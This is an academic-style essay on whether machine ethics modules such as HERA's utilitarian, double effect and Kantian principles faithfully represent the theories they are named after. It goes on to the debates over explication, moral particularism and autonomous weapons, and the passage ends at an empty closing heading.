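# How faithfully machine ethics systems represent the ethical theories they are named after

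## How one machine applies several ethical theories

Machine ethics researchers work between computer science and moral philosophy, building software that takes ethical considerations into account when it recommends or chooses an action. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues surveyed 48 such systems. About half draw on a single type of ethical theory, and about a quarter combine two or more. In roughly half of the combined systems, one theory dominates. For example, a program might follow fixed rules and add up benefits and harms only when two rules conflict.

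A multi-theory reasoner contains separate modules, each of which applies one ethical principle or theory to the same case and returns its own verdict, such as permissible, forbidden or not applicable. For example, the utilitarian module might return "permissible" for a lie while another module returns "forbidden". How much this tells the user about utilitarianism depends on how closely the utilitarian module's computation matches what utilitarians hold.

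### The four theories

Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on well-being. In act utilitarianism, an act is right if no alternative open to the agent would produce more total well-being, counting everyone's well-being equally. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the theory its classical form, took well-being to consist of pleasure and the absence of pain, a view called hedonism.

Immanuel Kant held that the rightness of an act depends on the principle behind it, not on its results. He called this principle a maxim, which states what the agent does and for what purpose. One formula of his supreme moral law, the categorical imperative, requires people to act only on maxims they can at the same time will as universal law, and another requires them to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Kantian ethics is the best-known form of deontology, the family of theories that start from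 duties.

Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle and starts from character. A good action is one that shows traits such as courage, honesty or generosity. Seeing which trait a situation calls for takes practical wisdom, a skill that comes with experience.

Care ethics is much younger; Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed it in the 1980s. Its defenders start from relationships and the fact that people depend on one another, and they distrust general principles. They give the most weight to attending and responding to a particular person's needs.

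Tolmeijer and colleagues compare three of the theories using one example, in which teenagers harass an elderly man on the subway and a woman comes to his aid. A consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their outcomes, as utilitarians do) approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. A deontologist approves because the woman fulfils a duty to help people in distress, and a virtue ethicist because she shows benevolence and courage. Their survey's classification has no category for care ethics, but a care ethicist would presumably approve too, because the man is vulnerable and the woman notices it.

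### How HERA represents a case

HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) is a well-documented software library for robots that applies several ethical theories. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) define three of its principles in full: a utilitarian principle, a Pareto principle from economics, and the principle of double effect from Catholic moral theology. They chose several principles partly so that a robot could signal uncertainty when the principles give different verdicts.

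HERA does not read stories. A person first writes the case down as a causal agency model, and every module then works on that description. The best-known case in the paper is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to run over five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. The model of this case has six parts:

- The actions are throwing the switch and refraining.
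- The consequences are "one dies" and "five die". Each is simply true or false.
- The structural equations fix how consequences depend on actions and on each other. Here they are `one dies := throw` and `five die := not throw`.
- The intentions list what the agent aims at with each action. A bystander who throws the switch intends the throw itself and the survival of the five.
- The utilities are whole numbers for how good or bad something is. The death of the one counts −1 and the death of the five −5; their survival counts +1 and +5.
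- The options say which action the agent performs. Each option contains exactly one action.

The equations must not be circular, so HERA can start from the chosen action and assign truth values first to the consequences that depend only on it, then to the consequences that depend on those, and so on until every consequence has a truth value.

Some principles also require judging what caused what. HERA uses a counterfactual test from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. One event is a but-for cause of another if both occur in the modelled case and the second would not have occurred without the first. The program tests this by setting the supposed cause to false, overriding any equation that would have made it true, and recalculating the rest of the model.

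Lindner and Bentzen (2018) illustrate the but-for test with a light switch in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. Pressing the switch turns on the light, provided that the bulb works, and the light allows someone to read a book. Without the press, the room would stay dark and the person could not read, so the press is a but-for cause of the reading. They also describe a case in which the test fails. An agent shoots someone who is about to die anyway from poison taken a minute earlier. The victim would have died without the shot, so the shot is not a but-for cause of the death. Halpern has more elaborate definitions for such cases, but HERA does not use them.

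Lindner and colleagues' term "direct consequence" can mislead, because it covers anything that an action causes in the but-for sense, even at the end of a long causal chain.

### Three principles as formulas

HERA represents each ethical principle as one or more logical formulas. A model checker, a program that determines whether a formula holds in a given model, uses the description of the case and the principle's formulas to compute whether the action is permissible. It also returns the conditions the action met or violated. The project's robot, IMMANUEL, turns this output into a spoken sentence, for example that the principle of double effect rules out a lie because the lie would use a bad means.

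To apply the utilitarian principle, the program adds up the utilities of everything that holds in each option, including the absence of harms if the model gives that absence a number. If u(w) is the sum for option w, then w is permissible exactly when u(w) ≥ u(v) for every available option v. Intentions and causes do not affect the result. The principle presupposes an account of what is good, which the numbers in the model express.

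The Pareto principle uses only the sign of each utility, not its size. One option dominates another if it has every good consequence of the other, causes no harm that the other would avoid, and either brings some further good or avoids some harm that the other causes. An option is permissible if no alternative dominates it, meaning that the agent could not have done better in one respect without doing worse in another.

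The principle of double effect brings in intentions and causes. The general idea is that an agent may accept harm as a side effect of doing good but may not use harm as a means to it. HERA permits an action only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The action itself has a utility of zero or more.
2. The agent intends no consequence with a negative utility.
3. The agent intends at least one consequence with a positive utility.
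4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of the action's direct consequences add up to more than zero.

### The trolley, the boat and the lying robot

Lindner and colleagues apply the three principles to the trolley case and two others. In one of these, an overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest man into the sea, he dies and the other three passengers survive; if they do nothing, all four drown. In the equations, the biggest man dies if the crew throw him overboard or if the boat sinks. His death counts −1 and his survival +1, the deaths of the other three count −3 and their survival +3, and the sinking itself has no number.

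In the remaining case, a care robot has to get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise and eat well. Mr. Smith is unmotivated, so the robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. The lie gives him a false belief, which motivates him to exercise, and the exercise makes him healthy. The false belief counts −1, health +5 and ill health −5. The robot intends only the lie and Mr. Smith's health.

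The utilitarian sums follow directly:

| Case | Acting | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley | −1 + 5 = 4 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Boat | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Lying robot | −1 + 5 = 4 | −5 |

Lindner and colleagues give sums only for the trolley case; the other sums are calculated from the utilities they list. They assign no utility to Mr. Smith's being free of false beliefs, so the sum for refraining from the lie has only one term.

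These are the verdicts they report for all three principles:

| Principle | Trolley: throw switch | Trolley: refrain | Boat: throw man | Boat: refrain | Robot: lie | Robot: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permissible | Not applicable | Permissible | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |
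| Pareto | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Permissible |

The Pareto principle gives different verdicts on the boat and trolley cases. Whatever the bystander does at the switch, someone dies who would have lived under the other option, so neither option dominates. On the boat, the big man dies either way. Throwing him overboard saves three people and adds no death, so it dominates, and the principle forbids refraining. In the lying case, each option has a drawback that the other lacks (a false belief or ill health), so the principle permits both.

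Double effect forbids the lie because it fails the fourth condition. If Mr. Smith had not formed the false belief, he would not have exercised and would not be healthy, so a bad effect is the means to a good one. Lindner and colleagues also describe a second model of the case, which assigns the −1 to the act of lying instead of the false belief. The lie then fails the first condition.

In the trolley case, the death of the one person is a side effect that does nothing to save the five, and all five conditions hold. Lindner and colleagues admit that the boat verdict seems to break the rule against harmful means. They answer with the but-for test. Without the throw, the boat sinks and the big man drowns with everyone else, so according to the model, throwing him into the sea does not cause his death.

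Refraining is "not applicable" under double effect because HERA models it as an action with no direct consequences, one that may let harm happen but never causes it. This leaves the principle with nothing to assess. Lindner and colleagues are not quite consistent about this, since they call refraining permissible in their discussion of the trolley and the lie but list it as not applicable in their table.

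All these verdicts are based on known utilities, but HERA can also represent uncertainty about utilities with a set of alternative models, each assigned a probability. In the paper's example, the choice is between baking a cake and killing three people, and the program starts with no information about whether cakes or deaths are good. It assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four models, one for each combination of good or bad cakes and good or bad deaths. After the program observes people praising a cake, the probability that baking is permissible rises from 0.50 to 0.80 under double effect. It stays at 0.50 under the utilitarian principle, since a good cake could still be worse than the alternative. The utilitarian probability reaches 0.80 only after the program also observes people condemning a death.

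### Additions to HERA, and other systems

Of the four theories above, only utilitarianism has one of these three modules named after it. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that the Pareto principle is not, strictly speaking, a moral theory. Lindner and Bentzen added a Kantian module in 2018. To support it, they extended the models to record persons, goals and who is affected by what.

The software now keeps all this information in one combined model, as Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, but each module uses only its own part. The utilitarian module uses the utilities, and the Kantian module uses the persons, the goals and the record of good and bad effects on each person. The modules can therefore work from quite different descriptions of the same case.

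The library has since grown. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* slides list seven principles: the utilitarian one, double effect, two versions of "do no harm", and three classed as deontological, including the Kantian module. Someone still has to write the model, which *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises as an important concern because a robot cannot revise its own causal graph when circumstances change.

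Other researchers have combined theories in quite different ways:

- JUNO, which Dennis and colleagues built around HERA, updates the utilities, goals and effects on persons as the context changes, for instance from day to night in a smart home.
- Ganascia wrote Aristotelian rules, Kant's categorical imperative and Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant as logic programs, according to Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*.
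- Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, evaluate whole sequences of actions under several theories at once, and test their planner on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.
- *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares a utilitarian agent, a deontic (duty-following) agent, an agent that combines the two and one that also tries to keep its commitments, all on tasks that conflict with moral considerations.
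- CHAL, the debate system in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), supports a range of ethics systems that includes Kantian, rule-consequentialist, virtue and care ethics.
- Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, instruct a language model to answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist (who asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject).

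Each "module" in the panel that Lee and colleagues use is a set of written instructions to a language model, and the panel has no formulas or causal model. They use it to find contested cases, keeping the 218 of 657 usable scenarios in which at least two of the five personas consistently favoured opposite outcomes. They do not present its answers as the correct moral ones. Even so, the panel raises the same issue as HERA, because a reader who sees an answer labelled "care ethics" will assume that the answer is related to care ethics.

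### Four questions about fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a module matches the theory it is named after. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that computer scientists who do not consult a philosopher may implement a faulty interpretation of a theory. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports a related worry that designers cherry-pick suitable features from an ethical theory without considering how they fit into an agent's wider moral reasoning. A module can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another, so it helps to assess four aspects of fidelity separately.

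The easiest question to test is whether the module gives the theory's verdicts. One can run the module on cases where the theory's defenders agree and compare its verdicts with theirs. But a match on a few cases is weak evidence, because rival theories often support the same act. All the theories in the subway example support the woman's decision to step in, so a module that approves of it could be based on any of them.

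A system's verdicts alone do not show whether it reached them for the theory's reasons. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a rule-utilitarian system, which follows whatever rules would maximize well-being in the long run, can look very much like a Kantian one. The two might even contain the same rules, but only a utilitarian would justify the rule against lying by its effects on well-being. HERA's two models of the care robot are a smaller example. Double effect forbids the lie in both, in one because the act itself is bad and in the other because the false belief is a means. To check the reasons, one has to look at which condition failed.

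One test of a module is whether it requires the facts that its theory treats as relevant. Kolker and colleagues observe that each theory needs its own representation of a situation: numerical values for utilitarianism, duties for deontology, moral character for virtue ethics. In an example from Tolmeijer and colleagues, John wants to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work, but he has the route wrong and accidentally tells her the truth. They argue that a Kantian will consider his action wrong even though it turns out well. A model that contains only John's words and Sally's journey leaves out the intention that decides the Kantian's judgment, and no formula could recover that intention from the model.

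A module may cover only part of its theory's range, because moral theories apply to much more than single choices between listed options. Utilitarians assess laws and institutions, and virtue ethicists ask how a whole life should go. Kant distinguished strict duties, which forbid particular acts, from wide duties to adopt an end such as the happiness of others, which leave people some latitude in how and when to pursue it. A module could handle every strict duty correctly and give no guidance on the wide ones. A verdict of "not applicable", as in HERA's double effect row, needs checking because it may reflect a real limit of the principle or only an omission from the model.

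## Whether a simplified module is a useful reconstruction or a misleading label

A module can do badly on all four of these questions and still do what its designers built it to do. HERA's Kantian module turns the formula of humanity into a test of how an action affects people. Lindner and Bentzen, who wrote it, said their goal was "not to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant" but to show that their own interpretation of his ideas could contribute to machine ethics. Some researchers find this reasonable. Others think a module named after Kant should match his ethics and will otherwise mislead its users.

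### The case for reconstruction

Lindner and Bentzen had a practical reason for their disclaimer. Their program must decide whether a specific action is permissible in a specific situation, and Kant's text leaves too many details open for that. For example, it doesn't precisely define treating someone as a means. Lindner and Bentzen wrote two definitions and let the person modelling the case pick whichever is more useful for the application. This is normal in software design, though it would be an odd way to settle what Kant meant.

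Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, asks for even less. He counts an agent as ethical if people would consider its behavior ethical in a human being. On his account, the ethical theory belongs to the system's designers, and the agent may contain only "a rather thin version" of it. Kant thought moral agents find the moral law through their own reason and obey it for its own sake, but Bench-Capon's deontological agent just follows rules. The designers work out what the rules should be, and they act for the sake of the moral law when they build an agent that follows those rules.

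He illustrates this division of labour with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In his version, each agent chooses in summer between working and playing, and an agent that plays will starve in winter unless a worker gives it food. The moral is that one should work, but Bench-Capon finds this surprisingly hard to justify on hedonistic grounds, since play is pleasant and work is not. He eventually appeals to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts food ahead of self-fulfilment. The agent's designers can give it a ranking that puts life above pleasure, and it will then choose to work without having to reproduce this argument.

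Bench-Capon also thinks that society needs ethical agents now and cannot wait for agents with moral motives of their own, which may be a long way off. He says that modelling full deontological reasoning would be "far from straightforward", whereas removing prohibited actions from an agent's list of options is easy. He considers the easier method quite adequate for a small system whose designers can foresee every situation.

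His standard works best where people agree on what ethical behaviour would be. People will disagree about whether a good human carer would lie to Mr. Smith for the sake of his health, so there is no agreed behaviour to compare a care robot with. Unfortunately, these contested cases are also where people are most likely to want verdicts from several theories.

### Explication

Lindner and Bentzen call their formalization a "rational reconstruction" and discuss its appeal as "an explication of Kant's ideas". They do not cite Rudolf Carnap, but philosophers associate both terms with him, and his account of explication offers a more principled defence of simplified modules. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap described explication as the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one. He did not think it made sense to ask whether the replacement was strictly correct,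 because the original is too vague to settle the question. One can only ask how satisfactory it is, and he gave four conditions for that:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Close similarity is unnecessary, and the two may differ considerably.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern the use of the new concept.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept supports many general statements, such as scientific laws or logical theorems.
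- Simplicity: the new concept is as simple as the other three conditions allow.

Carnap gives the example of the word "fish", which used to include whales in everyday speech. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them. The new concept was useful because zoologists could make many more true generalizations about the animals it covers, so it would be silly to complain that they had misinterpreted the old word.

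HERA's formulas are exact and fairly simple. There is also some evidence of fruitfulness. Lindner and Bentzen point out that their principle can forbid an action that harms nobody, which no earlier formalized principle could do. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) formalized Kant's other main formula, the formula of universal law, and found that it produces contradictions unless one excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh had not found this restriction in the philosophical literature.

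Similarity is the difficult condition. Carnap did not require a close match, but a module still has to agree with its theory in most cases, and four or five examples cannot establish that. The comparison with zoology is also imperfect. Zoologists wanted a better concept for studying animals and did not need to preserve what fishermen meant, but people who consult a Kantian module may well want to know what Kantians think. P. F. Strawson raised a general form of this objection to Carnap in 1963, arguing that a philosopher who replaces an ordinary concept with an exact one has changed the subject and left the original puzzle unsolved.

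### The case against the labels

Tolmeijer and colleagues, a team of ethicists and computer scientists, warn that computer scientists may misinterpret an ethical theory and that philosophers working alone may produce theories too abstract to implement. Misinterpretation can occur when someone translates existing ethical knowledge into a form that a machine can use, which every top-down system requires. People rarely state this knowledge in a structured way or in enough detail for concrete cases, so the translator has to interpret it and may lose or distort something.

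Their survey also suggests that even specialists can find it hard to check whether a program matches the theory it is labeled with. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the ethical theory behind each system, and after several rounds they still could not agree on four of the 49 papers. Some of those papers may have described their systems too briefly, so the disagreement does not prove that anyone misrepresented a theory.

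Singh complains more broadly that researchers who automate ethics rarely engage with philosophical literature, and that their systems often cannot withstand philosophical scrutiny as a result. Singh quotes Lindner and Bentzen's disclaimer and takes the opposite approach, arguing that a more faithful system will be more trustworthy. To make faithfulness testable, Singh wrote eight tests, including whether obligations ever contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit natural acts such as killing. Singh's system passes all eight, a 1976 formalization by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the underlying logic with nothing added passes none. The perfect score is not very surprising, since Singh used the same tests while developing the system. The comparison also leaves out Lindner and Bentzen's module. Still, the tests give critics specific criteria to dispute.

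HERA's robot, IMMANUEL, names a principle behind each verdict, which is a problem if trustworthiness depends on faithfulness. Someone who hears that the principle of double effect rules out a lie may take this more seriously than "my program rules it out", because theologians and philosophers have refined and defended the principle for centuries. But HERA's five conditions may differ from the principle they defended. Where the conditions differ, the listener trusts the robot because of arguments that do not support its verdict.

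The same risk arises when Lindner and Bentzen describe their Kantian module's verdicts with the phrase "according to the categorical imperative". Their disclaimer is only a partial remedy because it appears in a research paper, whereas a programmer who uses the library sees a component called `KantianHumanityPrinciple`.

A label can also make a theory look worse than it is. For example, a reader could reject double effect because HERA's module lets the crew throw the big man overboard, even though that verdict depends on the but-for test. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) describes a system whose simple rule against harm would forbid a surgeon to cut into a willing patient. Few deontologists would accept that verdict, so it is a reason to doubt the rule, not deontology.

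How serious these problems are depends partly on how people respond to the names, which is an empirical question. Lindner and Bentzen were investigating whether people find Kantian reasoning appropriate for social robots, which is a different question from whether people trust a verdict more when it is labelled with Kant's name.

Scholars also disagree about how to interpret Kant. Olson describes three interpretations of what Kant meant by a contradiction, and both Olson and Singh adopt the one that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard championed. Even a careful module will therefore represent only one of several scholarly readings. This makes "Kantian" a looser label than critics sometimes assume, but still a meaningful one. Korsgaard's reading is supported by published arguments, and other scholars have had decades to look for its weaknesses, whereas a reading devised to make a program run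 has received much less scrutiny.

### What a richer formal language is meant to add

Singh and Olson do not conclude that researchers should stop formalizing ethics. They want to do it with better tools. Olson's main objection to existing systems is that their rules apply only to actions, so they cannot distinguish reducing pollution out of duty from reducing it for public relations. Olson also criticizes Lindner and Bentzen for relying on an "informal and subjective notion" of what it is to affect someone. Olson's logic for the formula of universal law is meant to supply what is missing:

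- Purposes: the logic evaluates an action together with its purpose. Cutting Jan with a knife to get a job that Jan would otherwise get is therefore a different case from cutting Jan in a life-saving operation.
- Causation: rational agents who act for a purpose must take their action to be a cause of it. Omissions can be causes too, whereas HERA's double effect module treats refraining as causing nothing.
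- Willing: agents who will something do not also will its opposite, and they will everything that follows from it.

A richer language does not always represent a theory more faithfully. Under the rule about willing in Olson's logic, a bystander in the trolley case who wills throwing the switch also wills the death it causes. This removes the distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it, on which the principle of double effect depends. The rule may be acceptable for Olson's purposes, but it would make the logic a poor basis for a double effect module.

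In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, Nallur, Dennis and colleagues describe a more ambitious programme by two of the group, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Govindarajulu. Its formal languages can express knowing, believing, intending, perceiving, communicating and being in an emotional state. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that every credible ethical theory consists of declarative statements, which would make formal logic the natural way to express it, and that machine learning alone could never do this. They have used their approach to formalize double effect.

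Their co-authors are more cautious. Dennis writes that it is far from clear whether anyone has a philosophically satisfactory formalization of what it means for a machine to intend an outcome, as opposed to foreseeing it. If nobody has, an operator called "intends" could mislead people much as a module called "Kantian" could. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu have a theorem that artificial moral agents already exist. Nallur and Dennis accept that it follows from the definitions but, much like Strawson objecting to Carnap, doubt that the definitions capture what many writers mean by an artificial moral agent.

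All four agree that it is possible to formalize a kind of ethical reasoning adequate for many applications, even if it is not yet clear whether a single ideal formalization exists. Lindner and Bentzen could presumably agree too. Olson, on the other side, concedes that a person may still need moral judgment to describe an action properly before the logic can evaluate it. Some philosophers go further and deny that any set of principles, in any language, could capture good moral judgment.

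### What people use the verdicts for

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the people who hold them often have different uses in mind. Suppose a care home uses a module only to help a robot choose between actions. If the staff have checked the robot's choices and find them acceptable, it matters little whether a Kant scholar would recognize the module as Kantian. Bench-Capon's standard suits this use, and the designers could remove the label without losing anything.

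The label matters more if people choose a module by its name, as HERA allows them to. Nallur would like a machine to follow whichever principle the people affected by its decision have said they prefer. One of his examples is a telepresence robot, which lets relatives or carers see and talk to an elderly person remotely. The carer may want access to the patient at all times, while the patient expects privacy in the bedroom. A patient who asks for a duty-based robot in the hope of more privacy can rely on that choice only if the module resembles the theory the patient had in mind.

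A system's explanations have to meet a higher standard than its choices. Singh uses Delphi, a system trained on human moral judgments, to show what goes wrong without a theory. An early version produced the judgment that the user should commit genocide if it makes everyone happy, and nobody could determine why because Delphi has no explicit theory. Bench-Capon agrees that an ethical reasoner should be able to explain itself and offer an excuse when things go wrong, but some of the simple agents he would call ethical cannot do this. If the designers have removed the forbidden actions in advance, the agent may not even have a record of the rules it is following.

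HERA does much better because it reports which condition an action violated. For example, "The lie would use a false belief as a means" accurately describes the program's calculation. Adding the name of a principle makes a further claim about a moral tradition, for which the calculation provides no evidence.

A module's similarity to its theory matters most when people use the module to learn about the theory. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, some researchers do machine ethics partly because they expect to understand ethical theories better by implementing them. A surprising verdict from a Kantian module, for example, can teach us something about Kantian ethics only if it comes from a feature that the module and the theory share.

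Lindner and Bentzen's disclaimer seems to give up this use, but they do not always keep to it. Their Kantian module permits a man to amputate a limb in order to survive, whereas the principle of double effect never allows a harmful means to a good end. They conclude that the categorical imperative is sometimes more permissive than double effect. They may well be right, since they report that Kant allowed amputation in such cases, but then the evidence is Kant's remark and not the model. The model shows only that their module permits something that double effect forbids.

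## The view that some ethical theories cannot be written as principles

Singh and Olson expect a richer formal language to bring a module closer to its theory. This assumes that the theory can be stated. Some philosophers deny this, at least for theories that start from good character. They hold that no finite set of principles could capture good moral judgment, a claim known as uncodifiability. If they are right, a richer formal language will not be enough for a virtue ethics module to represent its theory fully.

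### McDowell on kindness and rules

The best-known argument for uncodifiability is McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which draws on Aristotle and begins with the example of kindness. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason, unlike a lioness that defends her cubs by instinct. McDowell concludes that kindness is a form of knowledge, something like an ability to perceive what a situation requires.

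This ability must cover more than other people's feelings. Sometimes an action will upset one person, but the morally important fact is that someone else has a right to it. A person who was merely gentle would get such cases wrong, so a kind person must also recognize what fairness requires. The same is true of the other virtues, since any of them may matter in the same situation. McDowell therefore treats virtue as a single complex sensitivity.

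If virtue is knowledge, McDowell argues, that knowledge does not consist of general principles that the virtuous person combines with the facts to deduce what to do. HERA's modules work in much this way, with formulas as the principles and the causal agency model as the facts. McDowell's reason is that however carefully people write down what they think virtue requires, a case will eventually turn up in which applying the rules mechanically strikes them as wrong. They need not have changed their minds, because the rules never fully captured what they thought.

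McDowell argues that people can judge consistently without a principle, using an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, and then continues with 1004, 1008. The numbers up to 1000 fit both the correct understanding of the rule and the pupil's odd one. According to McDowell, people continue the series in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what, and no grasp of a rule independent of that sense could guarantee that they will. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgment can depend on it too and still be consistent.

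McDowell also rejects the idea that virtuous people settle conflicts with a fixed ranking of concerns. Suppose a friend needs comforting on the night of a pleasant party. A good person sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters, and the party then gives them no reason to stay away. In McDowell's terms, the party's attraction is "silenced" rather than outweighed.

The arithmetic example shows at most that consistent judgment does not need a statable principle. It does not show that moral judgment lacks one, since McDowell accepts that the rule for the number series can be stated, and a computer can easily follow it. To argue that moral judgment lacks such a principle, McDowell relies on the prediction that exceptions to moral rules will always turn up. He says little in its defence beyond Aristotle's remark that ethical generalizations hold only for the most part. The prediction is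 plausible, since people keep finding such exceptions, but unproven.

### Dancy on reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy is the leading defender of moral particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he distinguishes absolute principles from contributory ones. Under an absolute principle about promises, breaking one is always wrong overall. Under a contributory principle, breaking a promise always counts against an action, but the action may still be right for other reasons. W. D. Ross accepted contributory principles, though without a fixed ranking among them, but Dancy thinks morality does not need these either.

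He argues that a feature that counts against one action can count in favour of another, a view he calls the holism of reasons. For example, an action's illegality is often a reason not to do it. But if the law interferes in people's private lives where it should not, the illegality can be a reason to do the action as a protest. Breaking the law is the point of the protest, so the protester does not regard the illegality as a drawback that some larger benefit outweighs.

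A module that assigned law-breaking a utility of −1 in every case would misjudge the protester. In HERA, the modeller can instead choose new utilities for each case, and JUNO changes them with the context. But the modeller or designer has already decided whether the illegality counts for or against the action, and Dancy thinks principles cannot supply that judgment.

Holism still allows some principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that holism is a claim about what is possible: any feature that is a reason in one case could work differently in another. Some features might still count the same way in every actual case. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity defends a weaker particularism, on which only some features switch between counting for and against an action. Causing an animal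 to suffer is plausibly a feature that never switches. If Cullity is right, designers could write down part of morality as principles and would need judgment for the rest.

### Purves, Jenkins and Strawser on autonomous weapons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied uncodifiability to machines in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post by John Danaher, reconstructs their argument as follows:

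1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

They cite McDowell, Dancy and others for the second premise. For the first, they rely partly on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer has to work from explicit instructions and that such instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

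The conclusion does not imply that the weapons would do worse than soldiers overall. Purves and his co-authors distinguish moral mistakes from empirical ones, such as failing to detect a relevant fact, and practical ones, such as reacting too late. They concede that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who selects the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine without moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer the soldier.

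Their other argument is meant to answer this, and it does not depend on uncodifiability. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* points out that it applies even to weapons that make moral decisions as well as humans do. Purves and his co-authors hold that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions in war should act for the right reasons. To act for a reason, an agent must take some consideration to count in favour of the act, and they think a machine lacks the attitudes this requires. They compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who cannot appreciate moral reasons. They do not call for an absolute ban, because they accept that other considerations, such as far fewer mistakes, could outweigh this objection.

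In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), Young replies that this argument compares machines with ideal soldiers. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but they may not. Young argues that, judged on reasons alone, a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to a real soldier.

The argument about right reasons has little force against a module that only reports verdicts. A textbook can state a Kantian's reasons accurately without acting on them, and so can a module. We can check whether the module's conditions match the theory's reasons without deciding whether machines have beliefs. The argument would matter if designers claimed their robot was virtuous, because Aristotle distinguished doing what a virtuous person would do from doing it as a virtuous person does.

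### Complex principles and default principles

Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, usually respond to exceptions by improving the principle. Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* gives the example of the rule against hurting people, which needs an exception for self-defence. Most people assume that there is a correct principle similar to the rough one.

Dancy's example can be treated the same way. One could say that illegality counts against an action unless the law interferes where it should not. But nobody can apply this principle without first judging where the law should not interfere. In HERA, a person would have to make that judgment and enter the result as a fact in the model.

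A principle can also hold only by default, as in "other things being equal, lying is wrong". A program can apply such a rule unless it finds a listed exception. But McDowell would expect the list to remain incomplete, and if the program has no list, someone must decide whether other things are equal. Richard Holton, Cullity's co-author, defends a version of particularism that fits this situation well. He holds that for each moral truth there is a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. On this view, a designer could repair each failure by adding a principle and never finish.

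In one sense, a complete code must exist. Most philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. In theory, then, one could list every possible situation with its correct verdict, and a program containing the list would always give the right verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides generally refuse to count such a list as a set of moral principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing.

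### Learning from cases

Danaher objects that Purves and his co-authors overlook machine learning, because a programmer does not need to state the principles of moral judgment if a system can learn its own from a large set of examples. Tolmeijer and colleagues call this approach bottom-up, contrast it with top-down systems that apply a theory, and also describe hybrids.

McDowell's own account of moral education makes this objection stronger. He says pupils learn from a few examples and some discussion of why each action was right, and then go on to new cases without ever hearing a universal formula. Dancy compares moral knowledge to knowing how to use the word "and", which has many uses and perhaps no core meaning. Language models now use "and" competently, although nobody wrote out rules for all its uses.

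In the argument of Purves and his co-authors, "codifiable" can mean two things. It may mean that someone could state moral judgment as principles and reason from them. On this reading, McDowell's argument supports the second premise, but the first is doubtful because a system may learn without stated principles. "Codifiable" may instead mean that some finite procedure could produce the judgments. The first premise is then true of any computer program, including a trained neural network, but neither McDowell nor Dancy shows that no such procedure exists.

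This does not prove that learning will succeed. McDowell thinks a few examples are enough for human pupils because they share a nature and way of life with their teachers. A machine might learn from the same examples but apply them differently to new cases, like the pupil who writes 1004. Delphi's judgment about genocide looks like a mistake of this kind. It shows that a system that answers familiar questions well may still get new ones wrong, though one error by an early system does not show that machines cannot learn moral judgment.

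Learning from examples also helps HERA less than it helps machine ethics in general. A trained virtue ethics module might give better verdicts than one made of formulas. But HERA also shows which condition an action violated, and a trained module could not do this unless its designers found out how it reached its verdicts.

### What uncodifiability means for a module

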